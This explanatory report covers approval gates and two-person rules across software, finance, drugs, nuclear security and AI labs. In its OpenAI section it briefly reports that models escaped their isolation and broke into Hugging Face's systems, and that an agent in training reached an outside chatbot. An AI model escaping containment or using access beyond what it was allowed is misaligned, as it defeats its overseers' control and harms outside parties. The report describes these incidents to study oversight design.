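# Human approval gates in automated decisions: designed and mandated sign-offs, and who is accountable for them

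## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in a process where an action cannot take effect until someone with the authority to refuse it has accepted it. Banks use gates for large payments, building clients use them for work that later construction will cover, and software companies use them for code changes. The approver is the person, group or system that decides at the gate. Some organisations choose their gates, while for others the law or an outside standard requires them, but the gates work in much the same way.

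Code changes illustrate how an approval gate works well, because the software that stores the code also enforces the gate. Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to change how refunds are calculated. The developer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a request to merge the edited copy into the main version. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a hosting service, and has turned on a setting, described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, that prevents anyone from merging without an approving review. A colleague opens the request and sees which lines were removed and added, along with the results of the automated tests. The tests pass, but the colleague notices that a customer who returns half an order would get the whole delivery charge back, and chooses "Request changes". The developer tries to merge anyway and gets an error message. The developer then submits a corrected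 version, and the colleague approves it. GitHub records which changes the approval covered, the merge goes through, and the new refund code goes live.

That story contains all the parts of a gate. The developer is the proposer, the colleague is the approver, and the changed lines and test results are the evidence. The colleague had the power to refuse and used it. GitHub blocked the merge until approval, and a record now links a named person to a particular set of changes. Passing tests count as part of the evidence. *How to Commit*, from Apache Ambari, an open-source project for managing clusters of servers, describes a green check as "evidence, not a substitute for technical review".

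The record of an approval matters because an approval covers one version of one thing. If the developer adds ten lines after the colleague has approved, nobody has approved those ten lines. GitHub offers an optional setting that cancels an approval when the changes no longer match what the reviewer accepted. With that setting off, unread lines can be merged under the old approval. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) reports a related failure in a system that generates research packages. In July 2026 a batch passed every automated check, yet the package contained a certificate recording a fail at 60 points and a report showing a top grade at 100. Each document was valid by its own rules. Liu argues that approval of one document cannot authorise publication of the whole package, which seems right.

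The power to refuse is the part of an approval gate most often missing in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to intervene.

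### Four things that are not gates

Advice is the easiest to distinguish from an approval gate, because an action can go ahead despite an adviser's objection. In the open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation, anyone may vote on a decision, but the *ASF Glossary* explains that only the votes of the project's own committee are binding and the rest are advisory. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. TechDispatch notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

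A notification can look exactly like a request for approval until nobody replies. The South Australia Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025) provides for both on the same building site. At a "hold point", which is a gate, the contractor must stop until the client releases the work. At a "witness point", which is a notification with a window for objections, the contractor tells the client that the work is ready, waits for a set period, and may carry on if the client has neither released it nor commented. If the client's engineer is too ill or busy to respond, work stays stopped at the hold point but may continue past the witness point once the waiting period ends.

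US drug regulation makes the same distinction among manufacturing changes. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), a change with substantial potential to harm a drug's quality faces an approval gate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the change before the company distributes anything made with it. For a change with moderate potential, the company submits the paperwork and may usually begin distribution 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency replies within that time that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. For some listed changes in this category, the company doesn't have to wait. It describes changes with minimal potential in its next annual report.

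A process can also have a proposal and a record but no approver. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) announced an option for projects to make developers use pull requests without requiring anyone to review them. It was meant for teams that wanted to track changes without waiting for approval.

Monitoring lets an action happen and reviews it later. The Apache Software Foundation distinguishes this from gating in its policies for code changes. Under "review-then-commit", a change needs at least three binding votes in favour and no veto before it enters the code. Under "commit-then-review", developers make changes at will, and a colleague may veto one afterwards, which forces its removal. The Foundation recommends the second policy for rapid prototyping but acknowledges that it may let more bugs through. Auditors make the same distinction between preventive and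 detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, tells managers in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective. GAO adds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly correction follows. That is a fair reason to gate changes that a team cannot quickly reverse and to monitor the rest.

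An approval gate operates without anyone having to complain. An appeal starts only when the person affected contests a decision that has already taken effect, and TechDispatch points out that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them.

"Human oversight", the dominant phrase in European policy, is broader than an approval gate. TechDispatch defines it as at least one person who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Someone watching a screen with a stop button in reach meets that definition, but this isn't an approval gate, because every action goes through until the person presses the button.

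### Two borderline cases

A box that asks "Are you sure?" before a user deletes a folder is a reminder rather than an approval gate, because nobody's refusal is binding. The box briefly blocks the deletion and has a Cancel button, but the user who requested the deletion can also confirm it. If a colleague clicks Cancel, the user can start again and click OK.

The same box can appear when an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, proposes to delete the folder. If only the user can click, the deletion waits for a decision by someone other than the agent, which makes the box a gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as having a range of approval settings, from full autonomy to mandatory user approval for every action.

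An approval gate applies only to particular people. By default, GitHub exempts a project's administrators from the rules on its protected branches, so an administrator could bypass the review that stopped the developer in the refund story. When a reviewer who asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with write access to the code can dismiss the objection, although the change still needs an approving review. A project owner who knows about these two exceptions can turn them off.

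The other borderline case is the late signature. A manager signs a payment form on Friday for money that left the bank on Tuesday. The signature may be useful to an auditor, and a refusal might start an effort to get the money back, but neither can block the payment, so the signature is not a gate on it. A late approval can still be a gate on steps that have not happened yet. Under the eCFR rule on major drug changes, a factory can make a batch by the new process while the FDA is still deciding, but cannot distribute it. Zhou and colleagues describe a pattern called post-execution review, in which an agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. The person can block the next step but not the action that already ran, which helps little when the first step causes the harm, as with an email to a customer. Similarly, when the FDA disapproves a drug change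 already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug, but patients may have already taken some of it.

### Three jobs, and segregation of duties

Organisations build approval gates for three reasons and rarely write down which one they have in mind. A gate can catch errors, because a second reader can see what the first missed. It can deter misconduct, because someone planning a fraud has to get it past another person. It can also establish in advance who will have to explain the decision and bear the consequences, which makes that person accountable.

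Deterrence depends on segregation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes or carries out an action may not approve it. For payments, GAO says that different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods, so that no one person controls all its key aspects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee inspection* requires inspections by people other than those who did the work, and Apache Ambari forbids authors to approve their own pull requests. Segregation and gates can exist separately. A sole trader who must sign a form before paying an invoice has a gate with no second person involved, while a bookkeeper who reconciles last month's payments provides segregation but checks them too late to stop them.

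GAO accepts that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two people can agree to steal together. Dividing the work also takes more staff. Where an office is too small to do so, GAO asks managers to design another control to cover the risk.

A gate can do one of the three jobs well and fail at the others. Automated tests are good at catching certain errors. But on GitHub, anyone with write permission can mark a required test as passed unless the owner ties it to a particular app, so without that restriction the test does little to deter a dishonest developer. A finance director who countersigns engineering invoices without understanding them will miss honest mistakes, but a thief on the engineering team still has to fool or recruit a second person.

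The person who checks work at an approval gate is not always accountable for it, and making someone accountable does not ensure that they check. Under the South Australia Department for Infrastructure and Transport specification, the contractor keeps full responsibility for the work after a hold point is released, even if an inspector failed to notice a defect there. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. TechDispatch reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

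### Measuring a gate

Suppose that 100 changes arrive at a gate in a month, and that 10 of them are faulty. The approver's decisions turn out like this:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Faulty changes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all submitted items that the gate lets through, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that it stops, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of sound items that it refuses, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The gate reduces the share of faulty changes from 10% of those submitted to just under 5% of those approved, but it also sends nine developers back to fix changes that had no fault.

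The approval rate is the number that every organisation has, because the system logs it, and on its own it reveals almost nothing about the catch rate. An approver who refused 15 of the 100 changes by drawing lots would also have an approval rate of 85%, and would catch on average 1.5 of the 10 faults. If p is the share of items that are faulty, c the catch rate and w the rate of wrongful refusal, then

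approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)w.

Knowing the approval rate on the left-hand side still leaves three unknowns on the right. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the approver is idle or that the proposers are very careful. To learn the catch rate, someone has to find out about the faults that got through, which come to light later, if at all.

When faults are rarer, a larger share of refusals are mistaken. Suppose the same approver, who catches 60% of faulty changes and wrongly refuses 10% of sound ones, reviews 1,000 changes of which only 10 are faulty. The approver refuses 6 faulty changes and 99 sound ones, so about 94% of the refusals are mistakes. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 990 times, while the approver who reads them is right 897 times. Counting correct decisions therefore favours approving everything unread, so a sensible comparison has to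 weigh the harm from a missed fault against the harm from a wrongful refusal.

This arithmetic assumes that the approver has time to read. That was a fairly safe assumption when people wrote the proposals, but software and AI agents write them faster. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change can get through 48 in an eight-hour day. If agents send 500, the reviewer can spend just under a minute on each, or read 48 properly and leave 452 in the queue. One response that Zhou and colleagues describe is to let the agent run by itself and call a person only on certain signals, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. This shortens the queue, but software then decides which actions a person sees, and a fault that triggers none of the signals never reaches the gate.

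## Gates that organisations design and gates that outside rules impose

A designed gate (some people say "architected gate") is one that an organisation chose for itself and may change or remove. For example, an online shop owner who is tired of waiting for code reviews can turn off the GitHub setting that requires them. A mandated gate is one that a law, regulator, court or outside standard requires, and the organisation may not remove it by its own decision. A drug company faces a mandated gate when it needs the FDA to approve a change.

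Many gates fall between these two, and four questions help to place them: who created the duty to have the gate, who may waive it, what purpose it serves, and what happens if someone skips it. The shop owner made the rule, can suspend it, wants refunds to be correct, and might reprimand a developer who bypassed it. For the drug company, federal law created the duty, only the authorities can relax it, the gate is meant to protect patients, and skipping it breaks the law.

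Whether a gate counts as designed or mandated depends on who may waive it. The other answers show how much pressure there is to keep the gate, and they can suggest the opposite classification. Suppose the shop promises a large customer in writing that a second developer will review every change. The shop invented that gate, but can no longer drop it without the customer's consent. The power to waive a gate can also be partial. An organisation may be free to replace a gate with a different control, or to approve an emergency change late, but not to abolish the gate. The distinction is therefore a scale, and five sets of rules fall at different points on it.

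| Rule | Who created the duty | Who may waive it | Whom it protects | What follows if someone skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (card payments) | The card industry, through contracts | Not the company, though it may substitute another control | Cardholders and banks | A failed assessment and trouble under the contract |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US public companies' accounts) | Congress requires effective controls; the company picks the gates | The company may replace a gate, but its controls must stay effective | Investors | Possibly a public admission of weakness, and legal penalties |
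| SOC 2 (service providers' controls) | The company, under criteria from an accountants' body | The company | Customers | An exception in the auditor's report |
| EU digital resilience standards (finance) | The EU | Not the firm, though it may approve emergency changes late | Customers and the financial system | A breach of EU law |
| OpenAI's release review | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | The public | Mostly an internal matter; in part a breach of California law |

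These rules also differ in what they require at the gate. Some require a human, some a second human, and some only an approval by someone or something with authority to give it. How data-protection law treats a decision sometimes depends on whether a human took part in it. Most of the rules in the table require less human involvement than they are commonly thought to.

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that handle card data. A council founded by the card companies maintains it, and shops and payment processors are bound by it through their contracts with banks and card networks rather than by statute. According to *Code Reviews and compliance*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, compliance became mandatory in June 2005, and the code-review requirement dates from the first version.

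The clause on human reviewers applies only if "manual code reviews are performed" before release, according to the text of version 4.0.1 on WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard's requirements. In that case, "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about code-review techniques and secure coding must review the changes. Management must also review and approve them before release.

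A company needs at least two people to meet this requirement, and probably three. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, a guide on a compliance vendor's site, a person with formal accountability for releases counts as management if that person neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A small firm can therefore comply without anyone who has "manager" in their job title, but two developers working alone would struggle to do so.

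They could avoid the problem by automating the whole code review. WithPCI also reproduces a note to the broader requirement on code review, which allows "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". A company that uses only a scanner never meets the condition in 6.2.3.1, so the stricter duties fall on companies whose staff read the code, which is a little odd. A separate requirement, 6.5.1, still calls for documented approval of production changes by authorised parties, so a gate remains, but its wording doesn't specify a second human.

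The requirement also leaves unclear what management should look at. In older versions, managers approved the results of the code review. *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that managers were not expected to review the code themselves, but to sign off that developers had made the necessary corrections. In version 4.0.1, management reviews and approves the code change itself, yet only the reviewer has to understand secure coding. The sensible reading is that the reviewer catches errors and the manager becomes accountable for the release.

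Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* shows how a gate can move from imposed towards designed. The policy repeats the older PCI wording, so management must approve review results before release, whether the review is manual or automated. Clause 6.2.3.1 of PCI version 4.0.1 requires management approval only for manual reviews. Stanford's management approval for automated reviews is therefore closer to a designed gate, and the university could replace it with another authorised approval.

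PCI DSS also lets a company replace the prescribed steps with its own control if it can show an assessor that the control meets a stated objective. For requirement 6.2.3.1, the objective is a manual review process that "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities".

### Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes management responsible for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". That phrase does not mention approval by one person or by two. Management must assess each year whether the controls work, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.

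Suppose a telephone company changes the software that calculates its bills. A bad change could corrupt the revenue figure in the accounts, so the company decides on its own initiative that a colleague must approve every such change. Once management relies on that approval as evidence that the accounts are sound, though, the auditor will test it, and skipping it becomes a problem under a federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). GitHub's *3 ways to meet compliance needs without slowing down agility* lists code review under "SOX: Change Management", which fairly describes practice, although Section 404 of the act contains no such category.

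The act does require people to sign for the system of gates as a whole. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief finance officer must certify each annual and quarterly report, and in doing so accept responsibility for the internal controls. The company decides who, or what, approves at each gate. An earlier securities law, from 1977, requires individual transactions to follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can be a standing policy, so here too a manager need not sign every payment.

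SOC 2 gives companies still more freedom. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. Software companies obtain one mainly because customers ask for it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Under criterion CC8.1, the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion requires approval but doesn't specify that a human gives it.

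A second person's approval becomes a requirement when the company writes it into its own control. If the control reads "a second engineer approves every change", the auditor samples changes and checks that a second engineer approved each one. A change without that approval is an exception, even though CC8.1 does not require a second engineer. The company could have written a different control, but the auditor also judges whether the control is good enough to meet the criterion, and a rule that let anyone merge anything would fail.

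In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, RK asked whether others let an AI's pass or fail count as the authorised approval for certain tiers of changes, and how to stop Vanta's automated test from flagging merges that no human had approved. The second question suggests that a default setting in a vendor's product can feel like a mandate. Before keeping a human reviewer "for SOC 2", a company should find out whether the requirement comes from the criterion, its own control or the software it bought.

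### Financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks in their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies the technical detail. For all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, Article 17 requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The stated purpose is to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that changes are evaluated objectively.

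This is the clearest mandate of the five, since the law requires both the approval and the segregation of duties. But it separates "functions" rather than individual people. Two developers on one team who approve each other's work would satisfy the PCI DSS rule that the reviewer must not be the author, though a strict supervisor might say that they belong to a single function, with the same manager and deadline.

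One person can also hold two functions. GitHub's compliance guide quotes older PCI guidance on separating development from production, under which a developer could have a powerful account for one and a limited account for the other. This limits what the developer can do from each account, but it doesn't require anyone else to review the change. Using the same arrangement for approvals would be hard to defend under the EU regulation, because the developer wants the change to go through whichever account they use.

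It is less clear whether the approving function must use a human for each decision. The regulation refers to "natural persons" in its articles on identity and access but not in Article 17, which supports reading Article 17 as requiring an independent approval rather than a human one. However, the article also demands clear roles and responsibilities, and it is hard to see how software could hold a responsibility. An automated check is compatible with both points if a risk department owns it, sets its rules and answers for its results, and developers cannot alter it, though a supervisor could still insist on more.

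The regulation also makes an exception to the gate for emergencies. Firms must have procedures to "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve emergency changes after their implementation", and approval at that stage cannot block the change. Article 17 requires safeguards for emergency changes but does not define an emergency. If a bank labels a third of its changes as emergencies, the gate cannot block those changes, though the bank may have a signature for each one.

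### OpenAI's release review

OpenAI made one of its own gates public on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the three stages a model goes through. Researchers first train and test the model in an isolated environment. Staff then use it for real work, and finally OpenAI releases it to customers. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review.

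Once the model leaves isolation for staff use, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily people can monitor it.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI may deploy it, but that sentence doesn't specify who approves. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This separates advisers from decision-makers, but it doesn't require the people who approve a launch to be different from those who want it. The advisory group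 has a looser role in the 2026 account, where it *may* check the decisions at each stage.

Other developers have specified who signs off. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison, lists sign-off by Anthropic's chief executive, "Responsible Scaling Officer" and board for models that cross a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a stricter gate for training, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward). IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. The research managers in charge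 of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. A research head could therefore review a run that he or she is responsible for, but because each reviewer has a veto, the head of safety could still stop the run even if everyone in research wanted to continue.

The power to waive these requirements rests largely with OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the 2025 framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. OpenAI would also judge whether that condition was met. Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework follow a more formal process. Material updates go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish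 its reasons within 30 days.

The consequences of skipping the review depend on whether a model is moving to staff use or to public release. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, presenting it as an explanation of how its practices align with new laws. It is also OpenAI's formal framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so California can enforce a rule that OpenAI wrote. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released externally, and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. A public release is therefore nearer the mandated end of the scale than the earlier move to staff use, although OpenAI describes both as parts of one process.

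### The case for mandating a gate

An organisation pays the full cost of a gate, while outsiders often bear much of the harm that the gate prevents. As before, let p be the share of changes that are faulty and c the gate's catch rate. Let H be the total harm from one fault that gets through, s the share of that harm that falls on the organisation, and G the cost of the gate per change, including delays and wrongful refusals. Then

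the gate is worth having for everyone together if pcH > G,

but it pays for the organisation only if spcH > G.

Suppose 1% of a shop's changes are faulty, the gate catches 60% of them, and each fault that gets through does £100,000 of damage, mostly to cardholders and banks. The gate prevents an average of £600 of harm per change, so it is worth having if it costs £300 per change. But if the shop bears only a fifth of the damage, the gate saves it only £120 per change, and a shop that looks only at its own costs will drop the gate.

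One economic remedy is to make the shop pay for the damage, which raises s to 1 and lets the shop choose whatever gate works best. This works well where victims can trace the harm and the organisation can afford to compensate them. It works poorly for the risks in OpenAI's framework, which include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Compensation cannot undo deaths, and few organisations could pay for the worst of these incidents.

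Mandates also matter when a deadline is close, because the person who can waive a designed gate is often the person with the deadline. Competition makes this worse. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Outside scrutiny can also fall short of what was promised. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that chief executive Sam Altman had offered outside evaluators "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

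The best reply also comes from OpenAI's record, which shows that a company can stop under its own rules, even to its own disadvantage. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

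But both pauses came after something had visibly gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a company would do if there had been no incident and a rival was about to launch. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to "enact safety and security requirements". A law would bind its competitors too, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to ask and is also why a mandate might work where a voluntary gate would not.

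### The case against

Critics usually object that mandates fix a gate in a form that is wrong or soon will be. Many companies send software changes to a board of senior people outside the team, partly to satisfy regulators. DORA, a Google software research programme unrelated to the EU act with the same initials, found in 2019 that such external approval slowed delivery. It found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also encouraged teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. DORA recommends review by a colleague, with automated tests, and considers that enough for segregation of duties.

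This argues strongly against the board but less strongly against mandates. None of the wording quoted above from PCI DSS, Sarbanes-Oxley, SOC 2 or the EU regulation requires a board. DORA's finding also concerns failed changes in general, and a regulator may care more about fraud, which a survey of software teams is unlikely to detect. Companies have often built heavier gates than the rules require, perhaps because they don't want to explain a lighter one to an auditor.

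Fixed content is a more serious problem where technology changes quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete by August 2026 for models that can hack on their own. A company can rewrite its tests within weeks of an incident, while a legislature that had copied the 2023 tests into law might still be enforcing them. The solution is for the law to require an approval and specify who must be independent of whom, and for a regulator or standards body to revise the tests. The EU divides its financial rules roughly this way, with the general duty in the act and the detail in a delegated regulation, although even the detail took until 2024 to arrive.

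Paper compliance is a harder objection to answer. An organisation can remove a designed gate it thinks is useless, but it has to keep a mandated one, and the easiest way to comply is to sign quickly. The auditor then finds a complete set of signatures. Even a careless signature identifies someone who must explain the decision, as defenders of mandates can say, but it doesn't protect a cardholder whose details leaked through a flaw that nobody looked for.

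A mandate can reduce the problem by requiring results as well as signatures. The PCI objective is a step towards this, because it requires a review process to be "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". An assessor who took those words seriously would ask how many known vulnerabilities the reviewers had caught and missed, which a company could not answer from a log of approvals alone.

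## Two-person rules and clinical double checks

Organisations that doubt whether one approver is enough usually add another. A two-person rule requires at least two people to take part in an action, so nobody can complete it alone. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks to large payments and hospitals to medicines. The second person can add a lot of protection or almost none, depending on the rule's purpose and whether that person judges the action independently.

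### How organisations build two-person rules

The U.S. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) prohibits anyone from being alone in a "no-lone zone" with the chance to tamper with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. Both members of a two-person team must be certified under a programme that screens people for reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", which they must stop at once. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and neither can a guard at the entrance and a technician inside. Staff must report a violation if someone alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if they did not tamper.

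Most of this is monitoring, because the technician can act until the partner intervenes. Locks and keys turn it into an approval gate. One approved way to store critical components is in a vault with two padlocks on every entrance, where no individual can open both. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes a similar arrangement in missile silos, where the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The Air Force lets crews depart from the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count.

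Banks build the rule into their payment software. One employee, often called the maker, enters the payee, account number and amount, and the software holds the payment until a second employee, the checker, releases it. A bank can set a threshold, so that a £200 refund needs one person and a £200,000 transfer needs two. In a weak version, the checker looks at the maker's completed screen and clicks "Release". In a stronger version, the checker types the account number and amount from the original invoice without seeing the maker's entry, and the software sends the money only if the two entries match.

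Computer administrators can do even more damage than payment clerks, since some of their commands delete backups or switch off security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes "dual authorization" for such commands. The organisation lists the commands it wants to protect, and the system runs them only after two authorised people approve. NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. An engineer who has to shut down a leaking chemical plant, for example, shouldn't have to wait for a colleague's approval. For cases such as a threat to human life, a separate control lets people in specified roles override access restrictions, and the system records each override.

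### Stopping a thief and catching a mistake

NIST gives dual authorisation two purposes. For privileged commands, it is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. For changes to selected parts of a system, the NIST text reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* calls for two "qualified individuals" with the skills to judge whether the work correctly implements the approved change. Both are accountable for the change.

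To stop a thief, the second person mainly has to be honest and attentive. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal if given the chance. If any employee can send a payment alone, there is a 1% chance that a dishonest employee handles a given payment. If the software picks two employees at random, the chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 10,000. The risk is higher when thieves can choose their partners. Someone who always works with the same checker also has months to find out whether that checker can be bribed, which is why NIST suggests rotating the duty. A careless checker is nearly as useful to a thief as a dishonest one, since a false invoice is easy to hide among forty real ones.

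To catch a mistake, the second person also needs to understand the work and check it properly, so preventing fraud and catching mistakes can call for different people. A close colleague is more likely to know when a supplier's bill is unusually high, but is easier to recruit into a fraud than a checker from another department. Rotating checkers makes collusion harder, but it can also replace someone who knows the patient with someone who doesn't.

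### What a second check adds

Suppose 1,000 items arrive at a gate and 20 are faulty. If each checker misses 30% of the faulty items, one checker lets through 6 on average. A second checker who examines the items independently misses 30% of those 6, so an average of 1.8 get past both.

Now suppose that the second checker copies the first on half the items and checks the rest properly. Of the 6 faults that the first checker missed, 3 go straight through. The second checker examines the other 3 and misses 0.9 of them, so 3.9 get through in all. In general, if F is the number of faulty items, m the share that each checker misses and k the share of items on which the second copies the first, then

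faults let through = F × m × [k + (1 − k)m].

A second check therefore loses value in direct proportion to the copying. It catches 4.2 additional faults with no copying, 2.1 with half copying and none with complete copying, although the log shows two approvals in each case.

The second check also creates extra refusals. If each checker wrongly refuses 2% of the 980 sound items, one checker refuses about 20. If both must approve, the second refuses 2% of the remaining 960, which brings the total to about 39. With independent checks, the organisation therefore wrongly refuses about 4.6 more sound items for each extra fault it stops. That is worthwhile if the fault could kill a patient, but not if it is a typing error on a web page. The second person must also do about 230 checks for each extra fault caught, or 460 if half of those checks copy the first person's result.

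Even checkers who never speak to each other may miss the same things. Suppose that 10 of the 20 faults are easy, so each checker misses 10% of them, and 10 are hard, so each misses 50%. One checker still misses 6 faults, but two independent checkers miss 2.6 rather than 1.8, and nearly all of those are hard ones. A second checker with the same training as the first won't find any faults that everyone with that training misses. A different kind of check, such as a test that runs the software, would do more than having another developer read it.

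Requiring both people to approve is only one way to combine their judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to organise people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, as with a two-person rule. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project, so a second person may accept one that the first rejected. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

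| Who must approve | Faulty items let through, of 20 | Sound items refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 6.0 | 19.6 |
| Both of two, independent | 1.8 | 38.8 |
| Both of two, half copied | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Either of two, independent | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Any two of three, independent | 4.3 | 1.2 |

An organisation can accidentally create a polyarchy, in which either of two reviewers can approve a change, by letting a developer whose change is refused ask another colleague. The gate then lets through 10.2 faulty changes rather than 6, even though each one has an approval. The organisation can fix this by showing the next reviewer the earlier refusal and requiring an answer to it.

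Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later added committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* and weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. The last row of the table shows that a decision by any two of three independent checkers produces fewer errors of both kinds than a decision by one. Two people can check all 1,000 items independently and call in the third only where they disagree, which in this example would be on about 47 items. Some breast-screening programmes read mammograms this way.

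### When two people look less carefully than one

The table assumes that a checker works as hard with a colleague as without one. Sah and Stiglitz warned in 1986 that an organisation's structure also affects the errors its members make. If two independent checkers each relax because the other is there, and their individual miss rates rise from 30% to 55%, the pair let through about as many faults as one careful checker working alone. If the second checker also copies the first one's answer half the time, a rise to 42% has the same effect.

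The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case that extra people can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He identified three dangers. People may shirk because they expect others to do the work, or take bigger risks because they feel protected, which he called overcompensation. A single cause may also defeat the whole system, which engineers call a common-mode error. Institutional Investor recounts his example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its engines but more likely to have one explode and bring the plane down.

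Adding guards, like adding engines, can increase risk. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of 5 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 20 about 18%. This makes the site less safe if any one guard can open the door alone. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, points out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If several guards must open the door together, extra guards reduce the danger from insiders.

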